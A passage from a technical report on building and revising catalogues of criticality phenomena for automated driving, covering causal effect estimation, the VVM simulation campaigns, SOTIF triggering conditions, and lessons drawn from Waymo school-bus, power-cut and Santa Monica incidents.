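Engineers must also measure friction and the metric. Weather is not in the set because the nine variables already block every misleading path through it in the graph. Recordings of human drivers would not be enough, because the planned values come from the automated car's own software.

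Nine variables still require a lot of data. If the analyst divides each into only three levels, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and applying the formula requires observations with and without reduced friction in every combination that occurs in traffic.

The graph also assumes that a slippery road does not make the car slow down, because the adjustment set includes speed and planned acceleration, and such a set must not contain anything that friction influences. The result would show how dangerous low friction is for a car that drives as usual, which is useful for deriving a rule such as "drive more slowly". It would overstate the danger for a car that already follows such a rule.

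### Keeping, merging, refining or dropping

The table gives illustrative examples of how the answers lead to different decisions. Merging follows naturally from the check for existing explanations, although it is not a separate step in VVM's loop.

| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear association and no existing explanation | Keep and model | Reduced friction |
| Same meaning as an existing entry | Merge | "Bad road surface" and "degraded road quality" |
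| An existing causal relation largely applies | Keep as a special case and reuse the graph | Hidden cyclist |
| Weak association because the entry is too broad | Refine | Occlusion becomes "occluded pedestrian" |
| Too few cases because the entry is too narrow | Generalise | "Pedestrian behind a blue van" becomes "occluded pedestrian" |
| No variable in the metric responds to the candidate | Postpone and change the metric | Ice measured with TTC |
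| Association disappears after adjustment | Drop, or keep as a warning sign | Kindergarten near the road |

The last row shows a conflict in the method, because the definition of a criticality phenomenon requires only an association, while the fourth question requires a causal effect. A kindergarten building does not endanger anyone by itself, so its effect could be close to zero after adjustment for the number of children near the road. Because deleting the entry would remove a useful early warning, the analyst could keep it, mark it as an indicator and link it to "child near the road".

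An analyst who keeps refining a weak candidate by dividing it into special cases will eventually find one that looks dangerous by chance. Testing twenty special cases at the usual 5% significance level produces one false positive on average, even if none of them matters. The analyst should therefore check a refined candidate on data not used to refine it.

### What analysts have estimated so far

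VVM reports that it took only a few of its roughly 300 phenomena through these decisions. Even the friction graph contains no measured probabilities, and Koopmann and colleagues left quantifying it to future work. They published a new version of the paper in *IEEE Access* in 2025, which uses the Brake Threat Number as the metric for friction.

The most complete calculation is in Neurohr's 2023 talk, *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*. Neurohr simulated a car with a front camera at a three-armed junction, where a cyclist turns left and ignores the car's right of way. He used the CARLA simulator to run 900 random combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather. The metric was the braking deceleration the car needed.

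| Condition | Average effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion by parked cars | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low instead of high illumination | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| High instead of low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

With occlusion, the required deceleration rose from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². This supports keeping occlusion in the catalogue, at least for this simulated car and junction. The effect was easier to calculate than it would be with real traffic, because the researchers drew the parameters at random. This left little confounding of the kind found in observational data, such as parked vans being more common in busy streets.

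Later studies apply causal methods to related problems. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), who include several VVM researchers, adapt importance measures from fault tree analysis to causal models and try them on a perception system. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses causal graphs to make test scenarios more varied. It defines effects as Koopmann and colleagues do, for example how a vehicle on the left affects whether a collision occurs.

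*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) examines whether causal estimates can replace direct comparisons. Two simulated cars, a Lincoln and a BMW, drove every scenario. The researchers then kept only one car's results for each scenario, half from each car. Analysts of real traffic usually have similarly incomplete data, because they rarely observe the same situation with and without a phenomenon.

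Software described in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) could help to find candidates for causal analysis. It learns a causal graph from annotated dashcam videos, checks how stable the graph is when the data vary, and answers questions such as how rain would change traffic density. Li and Ortiz intend the results as hypotheses for experts to examine. An analyst could compare a learned graph with one drawn by hand and look into every arrow that differs.

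*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) measures an object's relevance by how much it changes the driving software's planned path. This requires no threshold for danger. But a pedestrian whom the software has not detected cannot change its plan, so the measure would assign no relevance to many cases of occlusion.

### When a metric does not respond to a real danger

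In Neurohr's simulation, the effect of rain was practically zero because CARLA did not model the influence of precipitation. Neurohr recognised this and concluded that the simulation had failed on this point. An analyst who saw only the numbers might have removed heavy rain, a real phenomenon, from the catalogue.

A metric can fail in the same way with real data, and the error can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the candidate raised the share of critical situations from 1% to 2%, and the metric had a sensitivity of 0.71. Suppose the candidate is ice and the metric is TTC, whose sensitivity falls to 0.2 on ice because many of the dangers there involve skidding without another road user nearby. The metric would then flag 6.3% of situations with ice (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.06) and 6.65% of those without, so ice would appear to make driving slightly safer.

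Occlusion is vulnerable too, because TTC is infinite while a pedestrian stands still behind a van and falls only after the pedestrian steps out. If most hidden pedestrians stay on the pavement, the measured association will be weak. The analyst could instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake if the pedestrian stepped out at that moment. At 50 km/h and a distance of 15 metres, it would have to brake at 6.4 m/s², even with no reaction time. However, this calculation assumes the dangerous event that the analyst wants to investigate, so it can show how severe the outcome would be but not how often pedestrians step out.

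Before interpreting a result of zero, the analyst should check that the metric can respond to the candidate. The causal graph must contain a path from the candidate to the metric, but a test with a known answer is a better check. For example, if a simulator gives the same required braking distance on a dry road and in heavy rain, it can't be used to study how rain affects friction. The catalogue should therefore distinguish "no association found" from "not measurable with this metric", and record the metric, threshold and data used for every candidate the analyst drops.

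## Turning phenomena into test scenarios and safety evidence

A catalogue entry such as "occlusion" is too general to test because it does not specify who is hidden, how fast anyone moves or what counts as a failure. VVM filled in these details for a car that drives straight through a T-junction towards a pedestrian crossing, where parked vehicles hide a person about to cross.

This is one of VVM's functional use cases. In *Functional Use Cases*, Westhofen and Neurohr build these from three urban junctions by adding road users and obstructions. In their version, a cyclist rides over the crossing, but the simulation campaign used a pedestrian.

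### From a description in words to a test run

The table shows the case at the four levels of detail. The abstract and concrete entries are illustrations.

| Level | Occlusion at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a crossing while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian who is about to cross |
| Abstract | An opaque object blocks the line of sight between car and pedestrian; later, the pedestrian is on the crossing and in the car's path |
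| Logical | Car at 2–30 km/h, pedestrian at 1–10 km/h, parked vehicles 0–11 m from their closest position to the crossing |
| Concrete | Car at 30 km/h, pedestrian at 5 km/h, parked vehicles at 1 m |

An abstract scenario specifies what must be true and leaves all other details open, such as the number of parked vehicles. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines an abstract scenario as a set of constraints in a temporal logic, a formal language that can express the order of events.

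A program can check whether a recording satisfies the constraints of an abstract scenario, so analysts can search real traffic recordings for the situation the scenario describes. Generating tests from an abstract scenario is harder, because a solver has to find a course of events that meets every constraint, and for constraints written in some logics, no algorithm always succeeds. With a logical scenario, software only has to pick a value from each parameter's range, so it can usually generate thousands of tests in seconds.

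VVM also worked on tools for abstract scenarios. An engineer draws the scenario as a Traffic Sequence Chart, a diagram with an exact logical meaning. A solver finds a course of events that matches the chart, and other software converts it for a simulator. *Simulation of Abstract Scenarios* (Becker, Koopmann and colleagues, 2022) took first steps towards automating this work, but in 2023 the conversion still worked only for motorways. For the crossing, the engineers went straight from the description in words to parameter ranges.

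A concrete test fixes the starting positions, the speeds and the behaviour of the other road users, but the car under test controls its own braking. The same test can therefore end in a safe stop with one car and a collision with another.

### The campaign of 100,000 runs

In their 2023 review, Neurohr and colleagues report 100,000 runs in the simulator CarMaker, in which they varied six parameters. For three of these, they later compared the fifth of the range where the phenomenon is strongest with the fifth where it is weakest.

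| Parameter | Full range | Phenomenon strongest | Phenomenon weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 2–30 km/h | – | – |
| Pedestrian speed | 1–10 km/h | – | – |
| Sideways offset of the collision point | −1.01 to 1.01 m | – | – |
| Distance of parked vehicles (occlusion) | 0–11 m | 0–2.2 m | 8.8–11 m |
| Friction coefficient | 0–1 | 0–0.2 | 0.8–1 |
| Visibility in fog | 40–170 m | 40–66 m | 144–170 m |

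The engineers positioned the car so that it would hit the pedestrian if it did not brake:

car's starting distance = car speed × (pedestrian's starting distance + offset) / pedestrian speed

Suppose the pedestrian starts 5 metres from the point where the paths cross and walks at 5 km/h. With no offset, a car travelling at 30 km/h starts 30 metres from that point.

The team used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random runs evenly over each parameter's range. This took fewer runs than a grid with ten values for each parameter, which would have required a million. In every run, a simulated camera measured how much of the pedestrian was visible. The car braked to a full stop as soon as it detected the pedestrian. Software calculated several criticality metrics over time and kept the highest value of each.

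The main results use MerLin, a metric developed in VVM that ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on positions and velocities. It was higher when the car or the pedestrian moved faster and when the collision point was closer to the car's near side.

Three phenomena, each strong or weak, give eight groups of runs. If the values were spread evenly, each group contained 0.2³ = 0.8% of the runs, or about 800. The comparison would then have used only about 6,400 of the 100,000 runs. Its results were as follows:

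- With no phenomenon, there were no highly critical runs.
- With any single phenomenon, highly critical runs appeared. For occlusion, they clustered where both road users were fast and the collision point was on the near side. Reduced friction gave a similar pattern but fewer runs of medium criticality. For fog, they were scattered.
- With two phenomena, the pattern looked like the two single patterns laid over each other.
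- With all three, both the average and the total criticality were highest.

Criticality thus rose with each added phenomenon.

### How much the simulation proves

The direction of the occlusion result was largely built into the simulation, because the car brakes when it detects the pedestrian and parked vehicles delay detection. The speeds and positions that produced critical runs are more useful, because test engineers can try them with a real car.

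The scripted pedestrian probably makes occlusion look more dangerous than it is, because it could not perceive the car and kept walking at a constant speed. Real people who step out from behind a van may look first, stop or hurry. Every run also began on a collision course, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often hidden pedestrians step in front of cars.

The campaign's simple braking model does not represent a realistic ADS, and it distorts the results in both directions. The car never slows down in advance near a hidden crossing, although a well-designed ADS should. But it also makes a full stop for any pedestrian it detects, however far away, which would be impractical in traffic.

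Some of the parameter ranges are also questionable. In the review, a friction coefficient of 0.1 represents ice, so about half of the runs in the lowest fifth took place on a surface more slippery than ice. The effect of fog is hard to explain. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 17 metres, while the camera could see at least 40 metres even in the thickest fog. Before using this result, an analyst should check individual runs for errors in the camera model.

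All the metrics indicated that fast road users and a near-side collision point are critical, but their results differed in other cases. When a very slow car met a fast pedestrian, MerLin and the Evasion Threat Metrics indicated high criticality, while the COP metric did not. When the collision point moved to the far side, COP fell the most and the Evasion Threat Metrics hardly changed.

In one of the slow runs, the car stopped just before the crossing without hitting anyone, but MerLin was still close to 1. The rule for the starting position makes such encounters likely. For example, a car at 3 km/h starts only 1.5 metres from the path of a pedestrian who is 5 metres away and moving at 10 km/h. The eight groups were compared using MerLin, so some of their measured criticality may come from harmless encounters like this one.

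VVM also simulated the original version with a cyclist, using the open-source simulator openPASS. The cyclist may stop at the crossing, dismount and push the bicycle, or ride across. VVM's *Simulation of Scenarios within the Criticality Analysis* says the purpose was to generate evidence for the causal relation of occlusion. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis*, call real-world data indispensable for checking a causal relation. By that stricter standard, the simulations can suggest that the causal graph is plausible but cannot confirm it.

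Engineers who only want to find dangerous cases can use fewer runs. Fehnker searched the crossing scenario with evolutionary algorithms, which select the most critical runs and vary them to produce the next set of runs. But engineers cannot use these runs to estimate how much occlusion raises criticality on average, because the runs were selected for their danger.

### From a phenomenon to one product's triggering condition

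VVM wrote its catalogue for a whole class of vehicles, whereas a hazard analysis covers one product, so the developer first checks whether a phenomenon can occur in the product's ODD and whether it matters for that vehicle. According to Neurohr and colleagues, a relevant phenomenon can then enter the analysis as a possible cause of a hazard. Under a broader definition of "hazard", it can also be a hazard itself if the analyst links it to a specific kind of damage.

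ISO 21448 also requires developers to look for triggering conditions. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, then search for insufficiencies in the specification or implementation and for the conditions that trigger them. A catalogue of phenomena can help with both searches.

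Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard's definitions are partly circular. A triggering condition contributes to "hazardous behaviour", but the standard never defines that term and explains it only through triggering conditions and related concepts. They propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

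One example is a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. An ADS that cannot properly detect the load on the vehicle ahead may fail to increase its distance. This failure counts as hazardous behaviour, and the ice on the roof is the triggering condition. If the ice falls, that is a separate triggering condition, and a second insufficiency can matter, an inadequate evasive manoeuvre in the specification.

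For occlusion at a crossing, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Check the ODD. A shuttle on a closed site without parked vehicles may not need this entry, but a robotaxi does.
2. Check the sensors. A lidar on the roof may see over a parked car but not over a van.
3. Identify the insufficiency, for example a specification that does not require the car to slow down before a hidden crossing.
4. State the hazardous behaviour: the car approaches too fast to stop within the distance it can see.
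5. Write the triggering condition, such as "van parked within ten metres of a crossing".
6. Test the car with and without this condition.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) uses the last step to confirm a potential triggering condition and find the threshold at which it starts to affect the function. Engineers also need a pass criterion for each test. In the earlier example of a van parked five metres before a crossing, the view was only 9.5 metres. A car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 25 km/h or less. The developer could therefore require the car to slow to this speed unless its sensors can see past the van.

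### What a safety case may claim

Neurohr and colleagues list claims that a developer can make about a single phenomenon after it has passed through the process. The table adds examples of the evidence each claim would need if the phenomenon were occlusion.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Analysts identified and formalised the phenomenon and analysed its causes | Formal definition; data, metric and threshold behind the association; causal graph, its context and checks against real data |
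| The developer used the phenomenon and its causal relation in the safety concept | Entries in the hazard analysis that refer to the catalogue, with reasons for any exclusions |
| The developer used them to specify the car's behaviour | A requirement such as a lower speed at hidden crossings, with the calculation behind it |
| Engineers derived test cases from abstract scenarios containing the phenomenon | The abstract scenario, the parameter ranges with reasons, and the selected tests |
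| Engineers used the associated criticality metric to set test requirements | The limit value and evidence that the metric responds to occlusion |
| The developer documented the evidence and attached it to the safety case | Versioned records that an assessor can inspect and reproduce |

All these claims concern the development process. To claim that the car handles occlusion safely, the developer also needs results from tests of that car. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a framework that stores each simulated layout with its measured results and links both to a claim in the safety case, so an assessor can trace the claim back to a reproducible test.

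VVM took at most a few phenomena far enough to support all these claims. The crossing campaign skipped the abstract scenario that the fourth claim requires.

### Combinations of phenomena

Testing phenomena one at a time can miss dangers that arise only when they coincide. In this invented example, a car brakes from 30 km/h without any reaction time:

| Condition | Pedestrian visible from | Braking distance | Result |
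|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, parked van | 10 m | 4.4 m | Stops in time |
| Ice, clear view | 40 m | 35 m | Stops in time |
| Ice, parked van | 10 m | 35 m | Hits the pedestrian |

There is reason to treat edge cases as several phenomena occurring at once. Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident with 16 phenomena. Night, rain and dark clothing could all have made the pedestrian harder to see, and reduced friction lengthened the braking distance.

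Testing every combination would take far too many runs. The next table uses the 116 phenomena that analysts could search for in GIDAS and assumes 800 runs per combination, roughly the size of each group in the crossing campaign.

| Phenomena at once | Combinations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,670 | 5.3 million |
| 3 | 253,460 | 203 million |
| 6, the median in urban accidents | about 3 billion | 2.4 trillion |

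Engineers can leave out impossible and redundant combinations. They can also test several combinations at once, since a run with six phenomena contains 15 pairs and 20 triples. But if the car fails, they have to remove phenomena one by one to find out which ones contributed to the failure.

Accident frequencies can help engineers decide where to start. The GIDAS results in Neurohr and colleagues give these values for three phenomena:

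| Combination | Accidents | Share with serious or fatal injury | Serious or fatal accidents per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting trajectories + right-of-way violation | 2,367 | 18.7% | 28.2 |
| Intersecting trajectories + occlusion | 2,384 | 18.2% | 27.6 |
| Occlusion + right-of-way violation | 1,158 | 20.9% | 15.4 |
| All three | 1,082 | 21.4% | 14.7 |

In 93% of the accidents with occlusion and a right-of-way violation, trajectories also intersect. A test with all three phenomena represents nearly all of these accidents, so a separate test of only the first two would add little. Neurohr and colleagues also suggest using risk values as benchmarks. To show an improvement over human drivers in this class of scenarios, an ADS would need to have fewer than 14.7 serious or fatal accidents per billion kilometres.

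Ranking by accident frequency can miss combinations that are rare or mainly affect sensors, such as low sun and a wet, reflective road for a camera. It is also unreliable for fatal accidents, because only about five of the 1,082 accidents with all three phenomena were fatal. Engineers could therefore reserve some tests for combinations suggested by the causal graphs. Ice with occlusion is a good candidate, because ice lengthens the braking distance and occlusion reduces the distance available for braking.

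## Revising the catalogue when traffic, vehicles or evidence change

A catalogue of phenomena reflects the traffic, vehicles and evidence at the time analysts compiled it. When these change, the catalogue goes out of date, and so do the hazard analyses and tests based on it. Developers therefore need a reliable way to learn about new events and a procedure for checking them against the catalogue.

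### Why a finished list goes out of date

Several kinds of change can affect even a well-known entry such as occlusion:

- New kinds of vehicle: an electric scooter rider is about as narrow as a pedestrian but much faster, so a parked van can hide the rider until very late.
- New rules: since 2020, German drivers have had to park at least eight metres from a junction, instead of five, if a separate cycle track runs beside the road. Occlusion is still the same phenomenon, but test engineers need different distances.
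- New places: German drivers may pass a stopped school bus with flashing hazard lights at walking speed. In Texas, they must stop if the bus displays its stop signals, so a car that followed the German rule there would break the law.
- New sensors: a lidar on the roof may see over parked cars, but dirt on its cover becomes a new problem.
- Changed behaviour: people may step in front of a robotaxi because they expect it to stop, and robotaxis may get in each other's way.

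Damm and Galbas warn that a scenario catalogue is not sufficient for approving vehicles in areas where the types and probabilities of hazards differ significantly from those in the reference database. The same reasoning applies to a single city if its hazards change significantly over time.

Evidence can change while the traffic stays the same. Investigators may correct their account of a crash, or researchers may develop a metric sensitive to a candidate phenomenon that analysts had dropped as "not measurable".

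### A procedure for revising entries

VVM's loop lets analysts add data and knowledge at any time, but its flowchart does not specify which events should reopen a finished entry. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) describes when to revise the French list of descriptors, the features from which engineers assemble scenarios. Engineers compare each new case with the list. If the list lacks a feature needed to describe the case, they add it. If the feature is listed but its value in the new case lies outside the range considered reasonably foreseeable, they extend the range. They then combine descriptors from the updated list into further scenarios, which can show where they need more risk analysis or data.

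An analyst could combine this comparison with VVM's loop. A review would start on a fixed date, such as once a year, and also after an incident, a change in the law, an expansion to a new area, or a change of sensors or software. It would have six steps:

1. Collect the facts, and record where each came from and whether it is preliminary.
2. Separate what happened in traffic from what went wrong in the vehicle. A programming error belongs in the hazard analysis, while the situation that exposed it may belong in the catalogue.
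3. Apply the existing definitions to the recording. Damm and Galbas argue that engineers need formally defined scenarios to find the gap between a catalogue and an incident.
4. Decide what to change, using the table below.
5. Release a new version of the catalogue.
6. Repeat the tests and analyses that depend on the change.

| Result of the comparison | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing entry fits | Add evidence | Child emerges between stationary cars |
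| The entry fits in words, but the formal test misses the case | Correct the formal test | Driver brakes hard, but just below the threshold |
| A value lies outside the expected range | Extend the range | Hidden road user moves at 20 km/h instead of at most 10 |
| The cause or appropriate response differs | Add a special case | Flooded lane instead of wet road |
| Known phenomena interact in a new way | Link the entries | Many traffic lights fail in dense traffic |
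| No entry fits | Add a candidate and start the loop | New kind of vehicle |

The flooded lane comes from a Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's cars might slow down but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on faster roads. An entry such as "wet road" would cover this case, but slowing down, which suits a wet road, is not a suitable response to deep water. Damm and Galbas refine the same entry for a different reason. "Wet road surface" explains why a car leaves a bend and hits a tree only if the analyst specifies that the water was deep enough for aquaplaning.

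### Keeping versions and repeating dependent work

Each entry should keep its number permanently, even if analysts later retire the entry or merge it with another. For every change, they should record the date, the reason, the previous wording and the data they used. Otherwise, later readers may misinterpret old results, for instance if the limit for heavy rain has since changed. Test reports and hazard analyses should therefore name the version of the entry they used.

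The amount of work to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New evidence only | Update frequency, severity and priority; check that existing tests include the values seen in the incident |
| Wider range of values | Run tests in the new part of the range; review hazard ratings based on the old limit |
| New formal definition | Repeat data searches and association estimates; regenerate the scenarios |
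| New entry or special case | Complete the loop; extend the product's hazard analysis; test selected combinations |
| New software or sensors, same entry | Repeat the tests for every entry that relies on the changed function |

Adding a phenomenon to the catalogue takes a lot of work mainly because of its combinations with existing entries. Adding one to a list of 299 creates 299 new pairs and 44,551 new triples. When an incident prompts a new entry, engineers can start with the combinations that occurred in that incident.

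### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the cars already had features that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because their software had determined that they were in its way.

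Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. As of 14 November it knew of 12 related traffic citations, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an e-mail from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, mentions a letter from Austin's school district reporting 19 incidents. The incident and citation counts measure different things, because not every incident leads to a citation.

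The phenomenon was already covered by Texas law, which requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, so anyone collecting candidates from that law would have found it. The French list of 218 scenarios includes a related courtesy, waiting for a bus to pull out. An analyst could therefore keep the entry "school bus with active stop signals", link it to "priority vehicle waiting behind or beside the car", and test the combination with a bus that appears to be waiting for the car to move.

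A software change has to trigger repeat tests even when the catalogue stays the same. The catalogue entry, the law and the buses were the same before and after Waymo's August software release, so if Waymo had repeated tests only after a change to its catalogue, it would have had no reason to test school buses again.

The incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to the NTSB, the car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

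The recall report's explanation does not fit this case, because the car requested remote help and received a wrong answer. The incident is further evidence for the same catalogue entry, but in the hazard analysis it is a separate path to the same failure, one that tests of the driving software alone would miss. DGITM's revision procedure would not cover this path either, because the procedure excludes scenarios in which remote intervention causes the danger.

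Investigators could also record how visible the signals were. Waymo said it had met the school district in December to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Light patterns and conditions could become parameters of the entry.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update. Its figure of 19 violations in Austin predates the January incidents and must therefore be too low. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This suggests an improvement,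 although police do not see every violation.

### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Drivers in California must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first.

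Waymo (2026) describes what happened in a filing to California's utilities commission. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

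The remote assistants' limited capacity explains how a problem that the cars could usually handle grew so quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. The cars hardly wait if 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this backlog, however often engineers repeated it.

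The entry "traffic light out of order" needs only new evidence, but the power cut also suggests two candidate entries, "many traffic lights out of order at once" and "stationary automated vehicle blocking a junction". Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, and that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

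The candidates do not fit VVM's definition of criticality perfectly. The definition covers the risk to the actors in a traffic situation, but a blocked junction can also harm a patient elsewhere who is waiting for an ambulance. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency personnel had to move its cars. An analyst can include the danger at the junction in the catalogue, but the operator needs a separate fleet-wide analysis of delays to emergency services.

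Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Engineers would need to test both measures with many simulated cars and a limited number of assistants.

### A child between stationary cars

The evidence about how a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 changed after the first reports. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March and based on video, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign and a child who got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front.

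An analyst who recorded "double-parked vehicle" for the SUV should therefore replace it with "pedestrian emerging between stationary vehicles". The analyst should keep the old classification and its source in the history, because NHTSA also mentions several double-parked vehicles nearby and the investigation is not finished.

This phenomenon was also on published lists, including the Euro NCAP tests and the French scenarios. In 2018, Damm and Galbas gave "child running out of a vehicle parked at intersection" as an example of a risk factor. The incident adds evidence to a known entry, but the details of the incident are still useful for tests.

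The crash happened on a 25 mph stretch, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If it braked at 7.8 m/s², about the most that dry asphalt allows, this took at least 3.2 metres. At that rate, a complete stop would have taken 3.7 metres from 17 mph and 2.9 metres from 15 mph.

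This rough calculation ignores reaction time and the child's movement, but it shows that a small difference in speed can determine whether the car hits the child. Engineers should therefore test speeds in small steps and include streets just outside the school zone. They should also define "school at drop-off time" by the distance to the school or the presence of children, rather than only by the signs.

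### How incidents reach the analysts

Regulators require companies to report some events after approval, but the rules differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Events | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Crashes in which the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of impact | Five days for serious crashes, including any in which a pedestrian or cyclist is hit; monthly for others with damage above $1,000 |
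| California's utilities commission | Stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help | Quarterly |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in its 2022 text | Critical occurrences, such as collisions with injuries; other safety problems that need a remedy; overall performance in service | Without delay; within one month; yearly |

The Standing General Order worked as intended in Santa Monica. Waymo informed NHTSA on the day of the crash and filed the required report five days later. But the order did not cover the school bus incidents, because no car had hit anyone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a media report about an incident in Atlanta prompted the school bus investigation. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded passing vehicles. An analyst who relied only on mandatory crash reports would have missed both the school bus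 incidents and the power cut.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to monitor incidents caused by automated lane keeping and report critical ones to the approval authority. Regulation No. 185 will extend monitoring to other automated driving systems when it enters into force.

The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to monitor the performance of authorised vehicles and publish its conclusions. It makes withholding certain safety information an offence but leaves most details of what companies must report, and when, to later regulations. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than assign blame. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

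ISO 21448 is a standard for developers and sets no deadline for reporting to an authority. During the operation phase, the developer monitors vehicles in the field, evaluates newly discovered risks and decides whether the system needs a change. DGITM notes that the standard requires a process for finding and handling dangerous scenarios that were unknown when the system was designed. This process can cover near misses and wrong answers from remote assistants, but outsiders may never see the results.

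### A shared database

Damm and Galbas proposed in 2018 that vehicles send data about risky situations to a common database kept by an independent public body. The body would analyse the data and distribute what it learned to all vehicles that could accept updates. Damm and Galbas call this "community learning". Each vehicle would have a permanent observation system, and a continuing safety procedure would replace one-time approval.

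The main argument for sharing is that a large fleet encounters rare events much sooner than a small one. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they would encounter a once-in-100-million-miles event about once a year. A company with a tenth of the mileage would wait almost ten years on average. With a shared database, it could add the phenomenon to its catalogue before its own cars encountered it.

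Liability is one obstacle, because a shared record could later be used in court to show that a company knew about a danger. This gives companies a reason to report as little as possible. Damm and Galbas see liability as an argument for cooperation, since otherwise each manufacturer carries the full risk for the content and process of every update. They propose a common standardised safety process, but this would not settle who pays if a shared entry is wrong or a company adopts it too late.

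Trade secrets are another obstacle. Damm and Galbas acknowledge that how well a vehicle perceives, predicts and controls a situation involves its manufacturer's key intellectual property, and they call for descriptions precise enough for approval that do not reveal it. The dispute over stoppage data in California shows how difficult this can be. Waymo first claimed that the figures from the power cut were confidential, then disclosed them voluntarily but maintained its confidentiality claims for its quarterly reports.

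Data protection also limits what companies can share. Recordings show faces, number plates and places, and removing names may not be enough. The date and location of a crash near a primary school could identify a child involved. For many revisions, companies could instead share a description of the phenomenon, the relevant distances and speeds, and the response that failed. Independent reviewers would still need access to some original recordings.

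Several existing systems cover parts of Damm and Galbas's proposal. NHTSA collects and publishes crash reports from different companies, and the NTSB publishes its findings on individual cases. Britain's national scenario database and the European SUNRISE project make scenarios available to more than one organisation. The proposal also includes near misses and requires the public body to turn the combined data into updates for vehicles.

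### What documented revisions contain

In their review, Neurohr and colleagues document the VVM catalogue only up to March 2022 and do not say which entries analysts reworded, merged or dropped. They describe changes to the method in more detail, such as the new option of discarding phenomena too weakly associated with criticality.

DGITM's 2022 document is more specific about a related list. It identifies the descriptors and values engineers added in a first revision, such as lanes whose permitted use changes. But that list contains scenario components, and engineers revised it while VVM was still running.

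Neither the VVM project's review nor the company and regulatory documents on the three incidents describe any revision of a phenomenon catalogue after the project. Waymo's recall report on school buses and its filing on the power cut describe changes to software and operations. The company may also have revised an internal list of phenomena, but neither document mentions one.

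## Measuring whether new phenomena have stopped appearing

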